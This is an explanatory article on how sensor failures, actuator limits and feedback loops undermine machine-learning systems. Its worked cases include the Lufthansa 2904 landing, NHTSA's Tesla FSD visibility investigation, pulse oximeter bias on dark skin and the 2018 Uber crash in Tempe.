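# Feedback loops and sensor and actuator failures in machine-learning systems

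## How does a machine-learned model observe the world and act on it?

A machine-learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes input data, such as the pixels of an image, a row of figures from a loan application or a string of text, and returns output data, such as a label, a score or a sentence. It has no other contact with its surroundings, so it needs a sensor to turn a state of the world into input data and an actuator to turn output data into a change in the world. In the broad sense of these terms, a sensor may be a camera, a log file, a form or a nurse's report, and an actuator may be a brake or a loan officer who acts on a score.

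Systems that contain machine-learned models go wrong in two ways at the points where a model observes the world or acts on it. First, a sensor or actuator sometimes doesn't do what the designers assumed, as when a reading represents something other than they supposed or a command has no effect. Second, the model's output sometimes changes the input it later receives, or the data its developers next train it on, which creates a feedback loop. These problems overlap because a feedback loop is often the reason a designer's assumption stops being true.

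### The world and the machine

The vocabulary for sensor and actuator failures comes from software engineering and predates the present use of machine learning. Michael Jackson, a British researcher on software requirements, distinguished the machine from its environment in the 1995 paper *The World and the Machine*. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) develops the distinction further. The machine is a computer together with the software that developers write for it. The environment is the part of the world in which people will notice and judge the machine's effects. The two interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both. In a lift, these include the motor switching on and the state of the sensor at a given floor. A passenger giving up and walking away is an event in the environment alone, which the controller does not detect.

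People seldom care about the shared phenomena for their own sake. They want the lift car to stop level with the floor, but the controller has no direct reading of the car's position. Its design relies instead on facts about the equipment, for which Jackson gives figures. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. A rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor switches off, so a controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will stop the car 0.25 inch below the floor. Suppose wear in the winding gear lengthens the coast to 10 inches. The car then stops 1.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip, even though the program contains no error.

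With a learned model in the machine, the same arrangement forms a chain from the world through sensor, input data, model, output data and actuator, then back to the world. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, describes a closely related scheme in which David Parnas and colleagues placed four variables along this chain: a monitored quantity in the world, an input variable and an output variable in the software, and a controlled quantity in the world. The input variable is an image of the monitored quantity, and the output variable is an image of the controlled one. Either image can be inaccurate, and the software cannot detect this from the image alone.

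### Requirement, assumption and specification

*Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, applies Jackson's distinction to a smartwatch that detects falls by elderly wearers, who may be unable to get up by themselves. An accelerometer and a gyroscope measure how the watch moves and turns, and a model classifies the readings as a fall or not. A controller written in ordinary code can then use the connected phone to call for help.

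Three kinds of statement describe such a system. A requirement states what should happen in the world and mentions only things in the world. A specification states which output data the software must give for which input data, and mentions nothing outside the software. An assumption links the two, by claiming that some piece of input or output data corresponds to some state of the world. For the watch one can write:

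- Requirement: a wearer who has fallen receives help.
- Specification: the controller outputs "call emergency responder" 30 seconds after it receives "fall detected" from the model, unless an input shows that the wearer has pressed the "I'm fine" button.
- Assumption about a sensor: the gyroscope's readings correctly represent the movement of the watch.
- Assumption about an actuator: emergency responders who receive a call respond to it.

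The assumptions and the specification together must guarantee the requirement. In symbols,

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

where ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, the statement on its right is true as well. A second condition, IMPL ⊨ SPEC, says that the program as written must satisfy its specification. Jackson insists that the first relation is an entailment and not an implication. An implication would be one more claim about the world, which could itself be false. Entailment means that a person can deduce the requirement from the listed statements with no further knowledge, so any fact that the argument needs has to be on the list.

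Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give a successful argument of this kind for a zoo turnstile. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The machine can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a person entering. However, a visitor has to push before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has entered. Entries therefore never outnumber pushes, so a machine that keeps pushes from outnumbering coins also keeps entries from outnumbering payments. The specification can use pushes in place of entries and mention only what the machine can sense and control. This substitution is exact as long as both facts about the turnstile hold, but it would fail if two children squeezed through on one push.

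The list for the smartwatch does not pass this test because nothing on it connects a real fall with the "fall detected" output. The list leaves out the model, which has to make that connection. Machine learning differs here from lifts and turnstiles because nobody can write down the pattern of readings that makes a fall, which is why the watch needs a learned model. *Gathering Requirements* instead specifies that the model should report a fall when the readings resemble the training data for falls. The falls in the training data must then also resemble the falls of the people who wear the watch. In the chapter's hypothetical example, developers collect their data in one network of senior homes and then sell the watch to people whose own homes have plush carpets, on which a fall produces a different pattern of acceleration. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data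 it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

Adding that assumption still does not produce a guarantee. *From Models to Systems*, another chapter of the same book, recommends that engineers treat every learned model as an unreliable function, since fitting a function to observations makes some mistakes unavoidable. If the model misses one fall in fifty, the watch cannot meet a requirement that covers every fall, whatever the designers assume about gyroscopes. They can weaken the requirement to cover most falls, or add another sensor to catch some of the rest. They could also require only that the watch call responders after a fall. That version does not need the fourth line of the list, because a call satisfies it even if nobody responds. It is easier to meet but less useful to someone who has fallen.

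A program that departs from its specification has a bug, and programmers have plenty of testing tools for finding bugs. A false assumption is harder to catch, since the program can still pass every test that developers derive from the specification. Kästner's chapter calls incorrect assumptions a much more pressing problem than coding errors in almost all discussions of safety, security, fairness and feedback loops. This is an experienced engineer's judgement and isn't based on a count of incidents, but it makes sense because whether the program meets its specification is the only part of the argument that developers can check without observing the outside world.

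Assumptions also differ in how long they last. Van Lamsweerde separates properties that follow from natural law, which do not change, from two less dependable kinds. A domain hypothesis describes the world but may not always hold, such as his example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. An expectation prescribes how people or devices outside the machine will behave, and the machine cannot enforce it. The fall detector depends on the expectation that wearers press "I'm fine" only when they are fine. People who feel embarrassed after a fall may press it anyway, in which case the wearer is a sensor giving a false reading. Once designers have written an expectation down, they can act on it, for instance by giving the watch separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now".

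### When the output comes back as input

Jackson's assumptions must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, a condition that matters a good deal for learned models. A running system may change its surroundings in ways that are hard to predict (he mentions traffic patterns and human habits), and if the developers predict these changes badly, their assumptions will be false.

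The smartwatch can also undermine its designers' assumption that people wear it all the time. Suppose it often mistakes gardening for falling, and each false alarm brings a worried caretaker to the door. Some wearers will start leaving the watch indoors when they garden. The developers then receive less reliable data about gardening, so the next version of the model raises more false alarms in the garden, and more people stop wearing the watch.

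Karl Åström and Richard Murray, on the Caltech page for their control engineering textbook, define feedback as two or more dynamical systems interacting so that each influences the other. A dynamical system is any process that relates inputs to outputs over time. The system runs in closed loop when the connections form a cycle, and in open loop when something breaks that cycle. A toaster on a timer runs in open loop because it heats for two minutes whatever happens to the bread. A driver who watches the road and corrects the steering is part of a closed loop.

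A feedback loop is not in itself a fault. Åström and Murray define control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, and without feedback the driver could not correct for a gust of wind.

A reinforcing loop enlarges a small disturbance, and a balancing loop counteracts it. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* gives a quick way to tell them apart by counting the links in which a rise in one quantity causes a fall in the next. The loop is reinforcing if the count is even and balancing if it is odd. In the gardening case, more false alarms lead to less wearing, less wearing leads to less data, and less data leads to more false alarms. The first and last links reverse direction, so the loop is reinforcing. With a thermostat, a warmer room leads to less heating, and less heating leads to a cooler room. Only the first link reverses direction, since heating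 and temperature fall together in the second, so the loop is balancing. It is easy to mislabel a link or miscount, so it is sensible to check the result by following one change all the way round the loop.

Control engineers call the reinforcing kind positive feedback and the balancing kind negative feedback. These names cause confusion because many writers use them to mean good and bad. *From Models to Systems* describes the loop behind a successful anti-smoking campaign as positive and the loop behind predictive policing as negative. In the engineer's sense both are positive, because people's reactions produce more data supporting the original prediction. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, found the same ambiguity in research on algorithmic fairness. They also warn that a loop's sign does not show whether it is stable.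 A reinforcing loop can level off when some quantity reaches its limit, and a balancing loop can oscillate.

### Fast loops, slow loops and hidden ones

A learned model can be part of two kinds of feedback loop. In a control loop, each action changes the next input while the model stays the same. When a self-driving car turns its wheels, the next camera image shows a different stretch of road, and this happens many times a second. In a retraining loop, the model's decisions change the data on which developers later train it, and one cycle may take weeks or months. The smartwatch's "I'm fine" button belongs to both loops. The watch displays a question, and if the wearer presses the button within 30 seconds, the watch takes the press as input and cancels the call. Developers may later store that press as the label "not a fall" and use it to train the next model. If an embarrassed wearer pressed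 the button after a real fall, the press turned away help, and the stored label also teaches the next model that such a fall is harmless.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, instead classifies feedback loops by how visible they are. A loop is direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the world. In one of the paper's examples, one system chooses which products a web page shows and another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the product system changes what visitors click on, including the reviews, so the review system's behaviour shifts although nobody has changed it. The two systems can also belong to different companies. A bug in one investment company's stock-market model can change that company's bids and, through the market,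 a rival's buying.

The paper draws these examples from experience and gives no measurements, but its point about detection doesn't depend on any. A direct loop is a statistical problem that one team can study in its own data, while a hidden loop appears in no single system's design documents, so there is no obvious person to notice it. Sculley and colleagues add that any loop is harder to detect when it works slowly, for example when developers update a model infrequently.

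### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues follow one decision through a pipeline to identify exactly what it changes on its way back to the model, which neither division covers. The system draws a person from a population. The person has a real attribute θ that matters for the decision but can't be observed directly, so the system uses measured features *x*, which stand in for θ imperfectly. A model *f* computes a prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*), and in a fully automated system a simple rule turns the prediction into a decision, for example "yes" if *ŷ* reaches a threshold. Later an outcome *y* occurs, and the pair (*x*, *y*) may join the data set for the next round of training.

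For a bank, θ is the applicant's capacity to repay, *x* includes the credit score, *y* is whether the applicant repays, and the decision is whether to lend and on what terms. That decision can affect every stage except the calculation of the prediction, so there are five types of feedback loop.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system next | People from a group that the bank often refuses stop applying |
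| Individual | The person's real attribute, θ | A loan pays for a van, the borrower earns more and can now carry more debt |
| Feature | The measured features, *x* | The credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
| Outcome | The outcome, *y*, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes the borrower more likely to default |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent |

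The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse, but the individual loop changes the person, while the feature loop changes only the record. An applicant who opens several lines of credit to improve a score has changed *x* but not θ. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when it runs through a strategic response of this kind. They admit that much of the literature blurs the line between the two loops, because researchers often model a change in a person's qualifications when they mean a change only in the visible signs of them. A bank will also struggle to tell the loops apart in practice, since it never observes θ.

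The loops in the last two rows exist only under certain conditions. An outcome loop closes only if somebody uses the outcome again, for example in retraining; otherwise the high interest rate harms the borrower but doesn't feed back into the system. An ML model loop exists only if the decision controls which outcomes the bank gets to record. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for the cases a decision let through. If the bank could learn how refused applicants would have repaid, its data set would still grow with every round, but the growth would not depend on its decisions, so there would be no ML model loop.

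Sampling, individual and feature loops can run without retraining, because they change the next application that reaches the same fixed model. By the definitions above, they are control loops, even though one cycle may take a year. Any of them also becomes a retraining loop once the bank trains a new model on the altered applications.

One loan can start several feedback loops. Suppose a bank classes an applicant as risky and charges a high rate, and the borrower defaults because of the high payments. The rate has affected the outcome, the default lowers the credit score that the next lender will use, and the training data gains an example of a person with these features who did not repay. The data doesn't show whether the rate caused the default or the borrower would have defaulted anyway, so the next model will treat the default as evidence that such applicants are bad risks in either case.

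Pagan and colleagues checked their five types against 24 papers, most of them on fairness, and claim only that the types cover the examples in that literature. They note that dividing the pipeline into more stages would give more specific types. The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a theory, because a designer can ask of each stage whether the decision affects it and how.

Feedback loops in the same system can have opposite effects. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform that recommends an item to two groups of users and retrains after each round. In one version, both groups had the same average interest, but the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of clicks updated the measured feature, and this feature loop gradually removed the error. In another version, one group was less interested in the item from the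 start, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. This sampling loop shrank the less interested group from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. The researchers chose the rules in both versions, so the results don't show how often real platforms behave in either way. They do show that knowing a system contains a loop isn't enough to judge it.

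## How can a sensor mislead a system that works as specified?

A sensor misleads a system when its reading has the expected form but no longer corresponds to the state of the world that the designers assumed. This can happen in a single pass from sensor to output, without a feedback loop.

### How readings come apart from the world

The simplest case is a reading that stops arriving. Software often reuses the last value or fills the gap with a default such as zero, so a lost reading becomes a frozen or false one. If a car's speed signal freezes at zero, the software receives the same speed input as it would from a parked car.

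A biased sensor still responds to changes but reads consistently too high or too low. Averaging many readings reduces random noise but not the bias. Sensing can also degrade when something comes between the sensor and its object, such as mud on a lens or fog over a road. The image then contains less information, but the camera still outputs the usual number of pixels, each with a valid value.

An accurate reading can mislead if the software treats it as newer than it is. A car approaching a parked van at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If the software pairs a radar reading with a camera image that is a tenth of a second older, the two estimates of the distance to the van will differ by 3 metres. In hospital records, the delay can be hours. A nurse may measure a temperature at nine and enter it at noon, and a model that receives only the time of entry will treat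 a morning fever as a current one.

Many inputs are proxies, such as a credit score used to estimate an applicant's capacity to repay. A proxy can fail even when it is measured correctly. For example, a person's number of hospital visits is a much weaker indicator of how ill they are if some patients live next door to the hospital and others live two hours away.

Learned models can also be misled because developers usually train them on stored data and write separate code to prepare the live data. Suppose a bank's training data includes each customer's daily spending, which a program adds up after the day ends. The live system calculates daily spending at ten in the morning, when the total is still small. The two numbers have the same name and unit but different meanings. Engineers call this mismatch training-serving skew.

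### Why the model's output looks ordinary

Hand-written code often stops when it receives something it can't use. Division by zero raises an error, and a programmer who knows the range of a gyroscope can reject readings outside it. A learned model usually contains no such checks. It gives a result for any list of numbers of the right length, including lists that make no sense.

A deliberately tiny version of the smartwatch's fall detector shows the effect. Suppose its only input is the peak acceleration *a*, in multiples of the Earth's gravity (g), and training has produced this formula for the probability *p* of a fall:

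p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − 3)))

A watch lying still measures 1 g, and the model returns a 1.8% probability of a fall. For an impact of 5 g, it returns 98%. If the sensor freezes at 1 g, the model will return 1.8% during every later fall. If the software replaces a missing reading with 0, the model returns 0.2%. If an update changes the unit from g to metres per second squared, a watch lying still sends 9.8 and the model returns more than 99.999%.

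All of these outputs are valid probabilities, so none of them would cause a downstream component to stop. The change of unit also shows why a confident output is poor evidence of a sound input. Inputs far from the training data push this formula towards 0 or 1, whereas a cautious person would become less certain. Larger models behave less simply, but an image classifier whose probabilities must add up to 100% still divides all of it among the labels it has, even if the picture shows none of them.

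A failure can also be hard to detect when a model has many inputs. If one of fifty inputs freezes, the predictions may become only slightly worse, and nobody will notice until someone compares them with what happened.

Learned models differ from hand-written code only in degree. Hand-written code raises an error only where a computation is impossible or a programmer foresaw the problem, and engineers can also check a learned model's inputs at run time. A simple range check would still pass the reading frozen at 1 g, because a resting watch should measure 1 g.

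### Lufthansa 2904

The landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is a clear case that involved no machine learning. The Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew died. *Gathering Requirements* uses the accident as its example of correct software failing because of a false assumption. The details come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

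Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 slows down with ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the software kept them shut until the sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. For the spoilers, one of two conditions had to hold:

- Both main landing-gear legs carried enough load to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6.3 tonnes each.
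- The wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots, or about 133 km/h.

*Gathering Requirements* applies this either-or rule to the thrust reversers, but the Main Commission applies it only to the spoilers. The reversers depended only on the shock absorbers.

To meet the weight condition, the two legs together had to carry only about a fifth of the aircraft's weight of almost 59 tonnes. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, and had added speed as their airline's manual allowed. They touched down at an airspeed of about 152 knots instead of the normal speed of about 130, so the wings were still carrying much of the weight. They had also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the flight recorder did not register contact by the left leg until nine seconds and 755 metres later.

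During those nine seconds the left shock absorber was not compressed, so the first condition was not met. The second required fast-turning wheels on both legs, and a wheel that barely touches the ground can't spin up. The runway also had a layer of water on it, and tyres can slide over water without turning properly. The Main Commission concluded that this effect, called aquaplaning, had probably begun at the start of the landing roll.

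The pilots could not override the rule. Four seconds after the aircraft first touched the runway, they set the reversers to full, but the reversers did not begin to move for another eight seconds. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. At the recorded average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared, it would have needed roughly 1,800 metres to stop from its speed at first touch, when about 2,030 metres of runway remained. Without the delay, the aircraft might therefore have stopped on the runway, although water on the runway could also have weakened earlier braking.

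The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and listed the aircraft's design among the things that affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The crew also received misleading information, because the control tower's weather data was late and the wind it reported would have come partly from ahead. But their cockpit display showed the true wind, and they did not act on it.

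*Gathering Requirements* gives the requirement as "no reverse thrust in the air" and places the fault in the assumption about what the sensors indicate. That is right but incomplete, because the reversers never opened in flight, so the stated requirement was met throughout the accident. An aircraft that meets the sensor conditions is almost certainly on the ground, but an aircraft can be on the ground without meeting them. That possibility matters only for a second requirement, that the braking devices work promptly after landing. A designer who writes down only the first requirement has no reason to examine the failed assumption that an aircraft on the ground will meet the sensor conditions.

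Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings activated a software function called MCAS. MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the wings appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. A small vane on each side of the fuselage measures this angle, called the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one vane on any flight. On both flights that vane gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not at a dangerous angle. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two vanes.

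### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes a car with learned models while a human driver supervises. It detects what is ahead using only cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The warning matters because an image in which glare has washed out the car ahead may resemble an image of an empty road. The model's output can then look normal, and without a separate warning the driver has no sign that information is missing.

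NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes its investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The failure therefore came at the detection stage, unlike in the 2018 Arizona collision, where an Uber test car's sensors registered a pedestrian seconds before the car hit her.

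Tesla started work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. Tesla has also described a technique it calls direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed this or in which vehicles.

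On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. This step could provide the basis for seeking a recall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. An estimated 3,203,754 vehicles were under investigation, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026). NHTSA had not announced that it had found a defect.

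The July letter shows how difficult it is to use software to check a sensor. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test its visibility detectors, and how often they raised false alarms or missed real problems. Because the detectors are learned classifiers, they can also suffer from distribution shift. Lowering their detection threshold catches more cases but causes more needless warnings and slowdowns. The agency asked about this trade-off, and about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene.

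A count of nine crashes is not a crash rate, and NHTSA has published no comparison with human drivers in the same weather. The true number may also be higher, because Tesla's record of its own failures, which is a sensor in the broad sense, had gaps. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

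### Pulse oximeters on darker skin

Some sensors give misleading readings more often for one group of people than for another. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, passes red and infrared light through it, and uses the absorbed light to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England supplied oximeters to patients at home and told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower.

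In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models from this scheme on 903 patients in intensive care. They matched 11,018 oximeter readings to measurements from arterial blood, which served as the true values. They measured each patient's skin tone with an optical instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a proxy.

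At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin. This small difference had a large effect near the thresholds. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the oximeter sometimes still read above 94%, which would lead a patient at home not to seek help. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. The rate on dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker.

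A calculation with invented figures shows how a small bias can cause many more missed cases. Suppose a patient's true level is 92%, a reading above 94% means the case is missed, and readings scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the average reading is 91.5%, about 16% of readings will exceed 94%. If the average is 1.5 points higher, at 93%, about 34% will. The number of missed cases more than doubles, but the root-mean-square error, the usual summary of a device's accuracy, rises only from 2.55 to 2.69 points, because random scatter makes up most of it in both cases.

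The international standard for oximeters relies on a single measure, root-mean-square error. It requires data from only ten people and sets no condition about their skin tone, so a manufacturer can comply without ever discovering the problem. Martin and colleagues also criticise draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration published in January 2025. The draft recommends at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones, but would allow a difference of 1.5 points across that range, which is at the upper end of the differences Martin and colleagues found.

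The effect of dark skin on an oximeter's accuracy depends on the patient's oxygen level. All five devices tested read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift on dark skin brought those readings closer to the truth. At low oxygen levels, the devices already read too high, and the shift increased the error. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the bias larger than it would be at home. Still, the direction of the bias agrees with earlier work. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found oxygen levels below 88% despite oximeter readings of 92% to 96% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients.

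The bias in pulse oximeters probably has a physical cause. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute it to melanin in the skin combined with light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model, but the results of a small clinical pilot, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, are consistent with their explanation. In the pilot, readings from conventional devices diverged between dark and light skin as oxygen fell, while those from a laser-based prototype showed almost no difference.

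Oximeter readings also go into hospital records, which developers use to train models that predict which patients will deteriorate. If a model predicts the next oximeter reading, the same bias affects both its input and the reading developers score it against, so the model can look accurate for everyone. Scoring it against an independent measurement, such as a blood test, would expose the error, but the model could correct for it only if its other inputs carried some information about skin tone.

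### How much does a second sensor help?

The usual remedy for an unreliable sensor is redundancy, which means adding another sensor for the same quantity. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Real sensors often share a power supply, a maintenance crew or the weather. Let *p* be the failure rate of each sensor, and *β* the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables both. Then, to a close approximation,

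P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* at 1% and *β* at a tenth, this is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%. That is eleven times the figure for independent sensors, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Adding a third sensor of the same kind shrinks only the second term, so the chance that all three fail is still 0.10%. Halving the shared fraction to a twentieth lowers the figure to 0.06% with just two sensors.

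A shared cause can make two sensors more likely to fail together even if it doesn't always break both. Suppose one landing in a hundred is stormy, and each sensor fails in half of stormy landings and 0.5% of the rest. Each sensor then fails in about 1% of all landings. Even if the failures are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors fail together in about 0.25% of landings, nearly always in storms. An engineer who tested each sensor separately and multiplied their average failure rates would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of about 25.

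The A320's spoiler rule accepted either load or wheel speed as evidence of landing. Neither test could back up the other when a leg wasn't pressing on the runway, because such a leg fails both. The rule also required both legs to pass, so one unloaded leg was enough to keep the spoilers shut.

Combining different sensors helps most when their failures have different causes. Two cameras facing the same low sun will both lose sight of the car ahead, whereas glare doesn't affect radar, and fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras. Radar has other weaknesses, such as trouble telling a stationary car from other stationary objects beside the road. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title doesn't establish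 what Tesla's engineers found.

With two angle-of-attack vanes, software can detect a disagreement and switch a function off, but it can't tell which vane is wrong. Three vanes allow a majority vote, but two with the same fault can outvote the third. In the English study, using all five oximeter models together would not have prevented the error, because they all read higher on darker skin. Testing a blood sample revealed the error because it measures oxygen in a different way, but it requires a needle and a laboratory machine, which patients at home did not have.

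## What can go wrong between a model's output and its effect?

A system can fail even when its model receives accurate readings and gives the right output, because the output may not have its intended effect. The pilots at Warsaw had this problem when the thrust reversers responded slowly to their command.

### The limits of an actuator

An actuator has a limited range. A car's brakes cannot slow it more sharply than the tyres' grip allows, and a hospital with four free beds cannot admit all ten patients a model marks as urgent. An actuator also needs time to move from one setting to another, so a steering motor cannot follow a command that swings from left to right ten times a second. Its precision is limited too, so a valve that moves in steps of 5% cannot open by 2%. An actuator often takes time to have any effect, as when a heater has to warm its own metal before it warms the room.

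An output's authority, meaning what the designers, the operators or the law allow it to do, often limits its effect more than physical constraints do. Designers may set this limit low on purpose. For example, a cap on automatic braking protects passengers when the software detects an obstacle that isn't there. But the cap also applies when the obstacle is real, because the software can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

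A model trained in a simulator where every command takes effect at once may learn to rely on movements that the real machine cannot make.

### When a controller keeps asking for more

An actuator is saturated when it has reached the end of its range and a larger command has no further effect. Saturation is a particular problem for controllers that accumulate error. Suppose a cruise control adds the car's shortfall in speed, in km/h, to a running total once a second and uses that total as the throttle setting in per cent. The total lets the controller hold the throttle partly open on a gentle slope even when the car is at the set speed.

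On a steep hill the total reaches 100, which opens the throttle fully, but the car is still 5 km/h too slow. After another 20 seconds on the hill the total is 200, but the extra 100 can't open the throttle any further. Then the road levels out and the car passes its set speed. If it runs 5 km/h too fast, the total falls by 5 a second, so the throttle stays fully open for another 20 seconds. In a real car the speed would keep rising during that time, which would bring the total down sooner but make the overshoot worse.

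Integral windup occurs when a controller keeps adding error to its running total while the actuator is at its limit. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the total during that time, so the controller needs data on what the actuator did as well as what it was commanded to do. Developers of learned models need the same information. If a log records a braking command of 9 metres per second squared when the brakes delivered only 7, a model trained on that log will underestimate how quickly a car stops when it actually brakes at 9.

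### When a correction arrives late

Delay can make a good controller unstable without any change to the controller. Let *x* be a car's deviation from the centre of its lane, in centimetres. At each step the controller corrects by *k* times its last reading. If the reading is fresh, the next deviation is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

With *k* = 1.5 the controller overcorrects, but each step multiplies the deviation by −0.5, so it soon dies out. Now suppose the reading is one step old:

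x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The table follows a gust of wind that pushes the car 16 cm to one side at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation with a fresh reading | 16 | −8 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Deviation with a reading one step old | 16 | 16 | −8 | −32 | −20 | 28 | 58 |

The second car does nothing at first because its reading predates the gust. It then corrects past the centre to −8. At the next step the controller still uses the old reading of 16, so it steers further in the same direction and the deviation reaches −32.

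We can find the growth rate by assuming that each step multiplies the deviation by a constant *r*, which turns the second equation into *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0. When *k* is above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of magnitude √*k*, so the deviation oscillates and the oscillations change in size by a factor of √*k* per step. With *k* = 1.5, they grow by a factor of about 1.22 per step. With fresh readings, the deviation dies out for any *k* between 0 and 2, but one step of delay halves the upper limit to 1.

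With fresh readings, *k* = 1 is the ideal setting because it removes the whole deviation in one step. But if the readings are one step old, the deviation repeats the cycle 16, 16, 0, −16, −16, 0 forever.

A correction that the steering carries out one step late obeys the same equation as one calculated from a sensor reading that is one step old. The effect depends on the total delay around the loop, including the time the model takes to compute. Engineers can compensate with a smaller *k*, but the system then corrects errors more slowly. At *k* = 0.5, the delayed oscillations shrink by about 30% a step, whereas errors shrink by 50% a step when there is no delay.

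### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

The software used an object's tracking history, a record of where the sensors had already located it, to predict where the object would go. When the object's classification changed, the software stopped using that history. The woman's classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other", so the software kept treating her as a new object. It predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane, even though her past positions showed that she was crossing the road. It never classified her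 as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added this pause because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres.

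The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limit. The design did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

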